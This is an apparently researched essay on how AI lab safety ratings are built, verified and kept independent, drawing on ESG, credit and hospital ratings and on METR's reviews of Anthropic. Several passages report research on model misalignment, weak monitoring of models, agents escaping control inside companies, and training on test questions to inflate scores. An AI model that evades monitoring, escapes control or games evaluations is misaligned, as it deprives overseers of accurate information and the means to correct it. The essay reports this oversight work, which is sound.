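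Meta, by contrast, does seem to have improved a little, though its change of rank is poor evidence for it. Its largest gain was in Information Sharing, from 0.85 to at least 1.3, and it answered the survey for the first time in these two editions. Returning the survey could alone account for about 0.07 of its 0.22-point rise, if reviewers weight the indicators in that domain equally. But Meta also rose in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, where reviewers credited it with more testing and with strong work on how a catastrophe could happen. Its Current Harms score fell from 1.33 to below 1.0, so the new indicators probably lowered its overall score if they had any effect.

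### Weakened pledges

The more important news in the summer edition is that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Axios rightly led with this, but it barely shows in the scores. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models approached certain danger limits, and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors don't follow similar ones. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own.

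A finding like this can't result from a change of indicators or reviewers, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. However, the change is in what the companies promise, and nobody knows whether they would have kept the old promises. One argument for the new wording is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The reviewers answer that if every company waits for the others, none of them will stop, and the result is a race to the bottom. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

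One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's Safety Frameworks score rose from 2.65 to at least 2.7, and Meta's rose from 1.62 to at least 1.7. Other strengths in the domain probably offset Anthropic's retreat, since reviewers also praised its framework for its detail and its outside reviews. A reader who followed only the grades would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments had become slightly stronger.

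A rater could avoid confusing a change in practice with a change in the measure by publishing a log of labs' commitments alongside the scores, with the old wording, new wording and date of each change. The log would take little work to keep, and it would still be useful if the panel, weights and indicators all changed.

### When a rater rewrites its old scores

Raters sometimes change past editions too. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared September 2018 and September 2020 downloads of what should have been the same historical data from Refinitiv, a major provider of ESG ratings, and found widespread changes to the scores. Liang (2021), in *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”*, notes that 87% of the scores in the sample had gone down and that Refinitiv often made such changes without announcing them.

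Investors and academics use old scores to test whether responsible companies make better investments, so rewriting those scores can change the results. *Is History Repeating Itself?* finds that companies with higher ESG scores had better stock market performance in the rewritten data, but finds no such link in the original data.

In a hypothetical example, two companies both score 60 in 2015, and over the next three years one company's shares double while the other's stay flat. In 2020 the rater revises the 2015 scores to 55 for the first and 40 for the second. A researcher who downloads the data now will find that the company with the higher score went on to do better, but no investor could have used that difference in 2015, when both scores were 60. Honest revisions can also produce this pattern if they are related to how the shares performed. Liang reports that the actual revisions were,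 though the direction differed between parts of the score.

Refinitiv's rewriting resembles the rescoring that raters should do when they change their method, except that rescoring should preserve the original score. When a new method lowers a score from 60 to 45, readers can see the method's effect only if the rater publishes both numbers. The original is especially easy to lose when ratings of AI labs are published on a web page, because an update can erase it. Keeping a dated copy of every version, with its evidence, would prevent this.

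### Have ratings changed what developers do?

The best evidence that ratings influence AI developers comes from the 2024 Transparency Index, when companies published new information in reports written for the Index. They had no other obvious reason to publish it then. Some of the effect has faded, since the number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to 7 a year later.

The 2025 scores also suggest that the pressure has limits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. These are the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the leading developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a transparency ranking mostly helps prevent the worst performance.

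The Future of Life Institute made recommendations to each company in its winter edition, which allows a rough check of what happened next. It advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did. It advised DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a safety framework, but neither had by the summer. It told Z.ai to set up and publish a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers still found none. It told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable, and later repeated the advice to all three. Half a year is a short time for some of these changes, but the one Meta made was among the easiest.

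Where companies did make larger changes, something other than the ratings may explain them. Anthropic promised in the winter to publish its whistleblowing policy and had done so by the summer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI had published its own earlier, but only after the press revealed how severely it restricted criticism by former staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

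The law is an even stronger rival explanation for the changes in safety frameworks. The institute itself links the latest round of new and updated frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The five companies with published frameworks are the four large American developers and Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. The three Chinese developers have been under the same pressure from the Index since at least the winter, and none has published a framework. SB 53 would explain this pattern better than the ratings would, although Chinese companies may also care less about a Western scorecard, and some of the American frameworks are older than the law.

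The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, probably had little effect on the 2025 transparency scores. Companies that signed it scored 11 points higher on average than those that didn't, but the Code came out midway through the year of work on the 2025 edition, so the signatories were most likely more open already. Wan and colleagues do think it influenced what companies publish. For example, Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code lists, to its framework. The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which the Transparency Index has indicators for. If those scores rise in the next edition, the law will be the main reason.

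A cleaner test needs a score change that the company did not cause. *Do firms care about ESG ratings?* (2024) uses Refinitiv's 2020 change of method, which moved companies' scores overnight without any action on their part. Researchers can then check whether the affected companies changed their reporting or their conduct. There are too few AI developers to copy this directly, but there are many indicators. A rater could randomly pick half of each company's weak indicators, make public recommendations on those, and check a year later whether they had improved more than the rest. New laws and press coverage would affect both halves about equally, so any difference would probably be due to the recommendations.

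## Verification and the independence of the rater

A log of commitments shows what developers have promised, but not whether they are keeping their promises. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation, given the stakes. If Birch tells the institute that outside testers had 30 days with its model when they had ten, Birch gets the same credit as Alder, whose testers did have 30. Somebody therefore has to check what companies report, and readers need reasons to trust whoever does.

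### Evidence that is hard to fake

Evidence about a developer's practice comes in roughly four kinds, which the table lists from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Kind of evidence | Example for outside testing | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Birch writes in a survey that testers had 30 days | One false sentence |
| Document | Birch publishes its contract with the testers and a dated record of their access | Forging records, or publishing only the flattering ones |
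| Third-party test | Outsiders test the released model themselves | Supplying a special version, or training the model on the test |
| Inspection with access | Outsiders read Birch's internal logs and interview staff and testers | Hiding records and getting several people to keep quiet |

Evidence is strong if a developer without the practice could rarely produce it. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that Birch's testers had the full 30 days. Birch would almost certainly say so if it were true (95%), but might well say so if it weren't (40%). Its statement therefore raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70%. If an inspector would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a confirmation would raise the probability from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or 95%.

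The order doesn't hold for every question. Testing a model shows a lot about what it refuses but nothing about whether employees can report problems safely. Press reports are also hard to place in the table. A leaked memo, for example, can be stronger evidence than a published policy because the company didn't choose to release it. The Future of Life Institute prefers companies' own documents to secondary reporting where it can get them. This is right for establishing what a company has said, but a former employee may be a better source on whether it is true.

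The institute's latest survey asks whether each outside evaluator has financial ties to the developer, has a role in its governance, or depends on it commercially. These questions are useful, but the answers are still only statements. A rater could show the kind of evidence behind each score next to it and cap the credit for an unsupported statement at, say, half marks.

### How many claims to check

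Inspection takes a lot of staff time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied a single question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The same effort at all nine developers in the AI Safety Index would take one person about five years (calculated here).

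A rater doesn't have to check everything, though, if being caught is costly enough. Let p be the chance that it audits a claim, d the chance that an audit detects a false one, G what the developer gains from a successful lie, and L what it loses if caught. On average, a lie is worth:

(1 − p × d) × G − p × d × L

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means:

p × d ≥ G / (G + L)

Suppose an undetected lie would raise a developer's score by half a grade point, a detected one would lower it by two points, and an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a false claim. To remove the expected gain from lying, the chance of catching a lie, p × d, has to be at least 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, so the rater has to audit 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, of the claims. The table shows how that share changes.

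| Case | G | L | d | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Smaller penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Weaker audits | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Rater only takes back the false credit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | More than 100%, so impossible |

The last row matters because a rater's natural response to a false claim is only to correct the score. A developer then risks nothing by lying, so audits won't deter it unless they catch every false claim.

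The condition assumes that a developer weighs the average result of a lie, but a false answer may come from an employee who never asked the testing team. The condition also covers only false claims, so it wouldn't stop Birch from dropping two tests to raise its published share.

### Who can make lying costly

A rater can impose some penalties itself. It can announce in advance that a false survey answer will lower a lab's grade by two points, then publish the details when it finds one. Governments control most of the heavier penalties. California's SB 53 fines large developers that break their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

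That is small for the companies concerned. If a better grade brought in $10 million of business and the fine were the only penalty, p × d would have to be at least 10 / 11, or 91%, to deter a false statement. Shareholder lawsuits could cost a listed company such as Meta far more, but shareholders would have to show that the false statement mattered to investors. Penalties for individuals may deter more than fines that a company can easily pay. Temple's business school dean went to prison for false rankings data, and the risk of prison might make executives more careful about what they sign in a survey.

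A large L also makes auditors' mistakes more harmful, because an auditor who misreads a log could wrongly accuse an honest developer of lying. The developer should see the finding and have a chance to respond before the rater publishes it.

### Random checks

CMS, the agency behind the hospital star ratings, has long checked what hospitals report about themselves. It picks some hospitals at random and others for particular reasons, asks them for samples of patient records, and has a contractor recalculate the results. If a hospital's figures match the contractor's too rarely, it loses part of its annual payment increase.

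The inspector general of the US health department (2017) reviewed these checks in *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data, But Should Use Additional Tools to Identify Gaming*. Almost 99% of the hospitals passed, and CMS cut payments to some that failed. But the inspector general found that CMS hadn't used unusual data to choose which hospitals to check, which made gaming harder to find. The high pass rate therefore may not mean that nearly all hospitals report honestly.

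The source that checkers sample from also matters. Lauren Backman, Richard Melchreit and Richard Rodriguez (2010), in *Validation of the surveillance and reporting of central line-associated bloodstream infection data to a state health department*, started from laboratory results instead of the infections that Connecticut hospitals had reported. Reviewers read the patients' records and found that the hospitals had reported fewer than half of the infections that met the official definition. Much of the underreporting was probably due to confusion over a complicated definition, but a check of the reported cases alone would have missed the unreported infections.

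A rater of AI labs should likewise draw its sample from a developer's internal list of model releases and test runs, rather than from the tests the developer chose to publish. It should pick the items at random after the developer has submitted its answers. Suppose Birch makes 40 claims, four of them false, and the rater audits ten. If an audit detects a false claim 80% of the time, the rater has about a 60% chance of catching at least one (calculated here). The rater should check some claims every time, because a false claim about whether a model can help make a weapon is worse than one about a bug bounty.

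Random checks require claims that someone can check, and Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues that companies don't yet make many. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim such as "our model is safe", but a weaker one to auditing "three outside teams had the final model for 30 days", which can be checked even though it establishes much less.

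### New questions for each edition

Tests need a different kind of check, because a developer can train a model on questions the developer has already seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' scores on a popular public benchmark with their scores on a new set of similar problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Those models are very old now, but the method also works for refusal tests.

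Keeping questions secret helps only for a while. A rater that tests a closed model through the developer's service sends its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle record them. The rater therefore has to replace at least some of the questions for each edition, but the new ones may be harder than the old ones.

The solution is to run last year's model on this year's questions. Suppose it scored 80% on the old set and scores 74% on the new one, while the developer's new model scores 79%. Comparing 80 with 79 suggests a slight decline, but on the same questions the new model is 5 points better. The old model may have dropped 6 points because the new questions are harder or because it had seen some of the old ones, but the comparison between the two models is valid either way. The rater has to test the old model on the new questions before the developer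 withdraws it.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's recent work shows what inspection adds and how much its value depends on the terms. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its own models. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which hardly counts as independent. METR has examined parts of these reports with increasing access.

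In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in the February report that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, the same kind of mistake raters make with silent companies.

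The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the fuller, internal version of the August report and did not inspect the company. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, the reviewers altered some wording and clarified some points but changed none of their conclusions.

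Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rater with only the public version couldn't have known this and might have graded the monitoring too generously.

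Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would have more access, similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto what the team publishes. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

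On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. This time METR drew on extensive non-public data, and it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

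Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than a silent omission. They still can't check the reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

Inspecting only one company can also distort a ranking. If Anthropic lets inspectors in and they find weak monitoring, its grade falls, while a rival with worse monitoring and no inspectors keeps its grade. A rater could give developers credit for admitting inspectors and put a wider uncertainty range on the scores of those that don't. Inspecting several companies on the same terms would be better still, and METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents escape control inside those companies. It states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except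 where noted in the text.

### Who pays the rater

The best-known conflict of interest in ratings arises when the rated party pays the rater. Bond issuers pay agencies such as Moody's and S&P to rate their bonds, so an agency that is too strict may lose customers. Until the 1970s, investors paid instead. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a few years only Moody's had the conflict.

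In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, because they would bring in higher fees or were of lower quality. A general change in S&P's standards should have affected the other bonds too, so the change in who paid is the most likely cause.

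Payments for things other than the rating can compromise a rater's independence. Many ESG raters also sell indexes, data or advice, and Leapfrog sells hospitals licences to advertise their grades. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Xuanbo Li, Yun Lou and Liandong Zhang, 2024) studied two ESG raters that Moody's and S&P had bought. After the purchases, the raters gave higher scores to companies that were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings.

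Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment tested these changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

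AI companies have no such pool. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what such evaluators may see or must report. The Gujarat result suggests that who chooses and pays the evaluators matters enough to decide at the outset.

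METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it did get free use of the company's models for the work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

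The second point seems right, and it means METR can't do what a bank supervisor with legal powers does. The first is harder to judge. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic about a threshold that matters to the company, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But a reviewer can publish one awkward finding and still give its friends the benefit of the doubt on many small judgements, where nobody would notice.

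### Conflicts among the AI raters

Raters can have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI disclosed that it helped the Emirati company G42 with its framework, and it published the reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's scores against the framework itself. The help is more likely than biased scoring to have distorted the result, because people who knew the criteria well may have made G42's framework fit them better than an equally careful one written without their help. SaferAI could have had someone outside the organisation score G42.

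In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Whether a company has endorsed the statement is now one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, so the institute is in effect grading companies on whether they support its own campaign. Stuart Russell, one of its seven reviewers, signed the statement.

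In the institute's defence, it lists the indicator openly, and any safety rating has to take some view of what safe development requires. Like the survey indicator, this one is worth only about 0.07 of a point overall if reviewers weight the domain's indicators equally. But a company could reject the ban because it thinks less careful rivals would ignore it, and that would be weak evidence of how openly the company shares information. The institute could move both endorsements and survey participation out of the score.

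The institute also has an old link to xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. There is no sign that this helped xAI, which received an F.

One author of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index joined Google after the scores were final. The author therefore didn't work for Google during the scoring, but job talks usually begin before a job does. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found in *Revolving doors on Wall Street* that credit analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had given it inflated ratings before they left. Nothing suggests that this happened at the Transparency Index, where Google's score was in the middle of the table. A rater can deal with this risk by requiring its staff to report job talks with a rated company when they start and to stop scoring that company.

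Access to test questions can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people learned of this only after OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score in December 2024. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement, and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. FrontierMath measures capability, but a safety benchmark that a developer paid for would raise the same doubt.

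### The European rules for ESG raters

The European Union regulates ESG raters through Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2, 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) authorises and supervises them and can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover. The regulation's rules are a useful list for designers of AI safety ratings to choose from, though they probably don't apply to most of the raters discussed here. The regulation wasn't written for AI safety ratings, and it exempts non-profit organisations that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes.

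| Rule for ESG raters | Would it suit AI safety ratings? |
|---|---|
| Get authorisation before offering ratings in the EU | No, since it could keep small critics from publishing |
| Don't sell consulting, audits or credit ratings from the same legal entity | Yes for consulting, which is the likeliest conflict |
| Keep analysts from trading in the securities of companies they rate | Yes, and extend it to shares in unlisted labs |
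| Publish methods, data sources and main assumptions | Yes, except for secret test questions |
| Show separate environmental, social and governance results, or the weights used to combine them | Yes, with safety domains in their place |
| Notify a company at least two working days before its first rating, so that it can point out factual errors | Yes, but with more time |
| Investigate complaints and report the outcome | Yes, from anyone |

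A company with the right to correct errors will point out the mistakes that lower its score and keep quiet about the ones that raise it, so corrections push scores up even when everyone is honest. Companies with large policy teams will also find more mistakes to report. Accepting complaints from employees, rivals and the public would balance this somewhat, and a public log of every correction would let readers see who requested each one.

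An obvious objection to rules for raters is that they give rated companies and governments a way to silence them. A licence can be refused or withdrawn, and a complaints procedure can exhaust a small rater such as AI Lab Watch, which was one person with a website. Raters can face this threat even without special rules, as Leapfrog's legal troubles show. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group whose founder is one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Encode called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it had legitimate questions about who was funding a group that had taken Musk's side in court.

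The European regulation addresses part of the objection by forbidding ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or with raters' methods. That formally protects a rater's opinions, but it doesn't remove the cost of authorisation or the fear of losing it. Japan's financial regulator instead introduced a voluntary code in 2022, under which ESG raters either follow each principle or explain why they don't. Raters of AI labs could adopt a similar code themselves, starting with a page that lists their funders, paid work and reviewers' ties to the companies.

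A voluntary code cannot bind a rater that ignores it, and this would matter more if the government began using grades to decide who wins contracts. But the government could then set conditions for the ratings it relies on, such as barring raters from consulting for the developers they rate, and leave everyone else free to publish any scorecard they liked.
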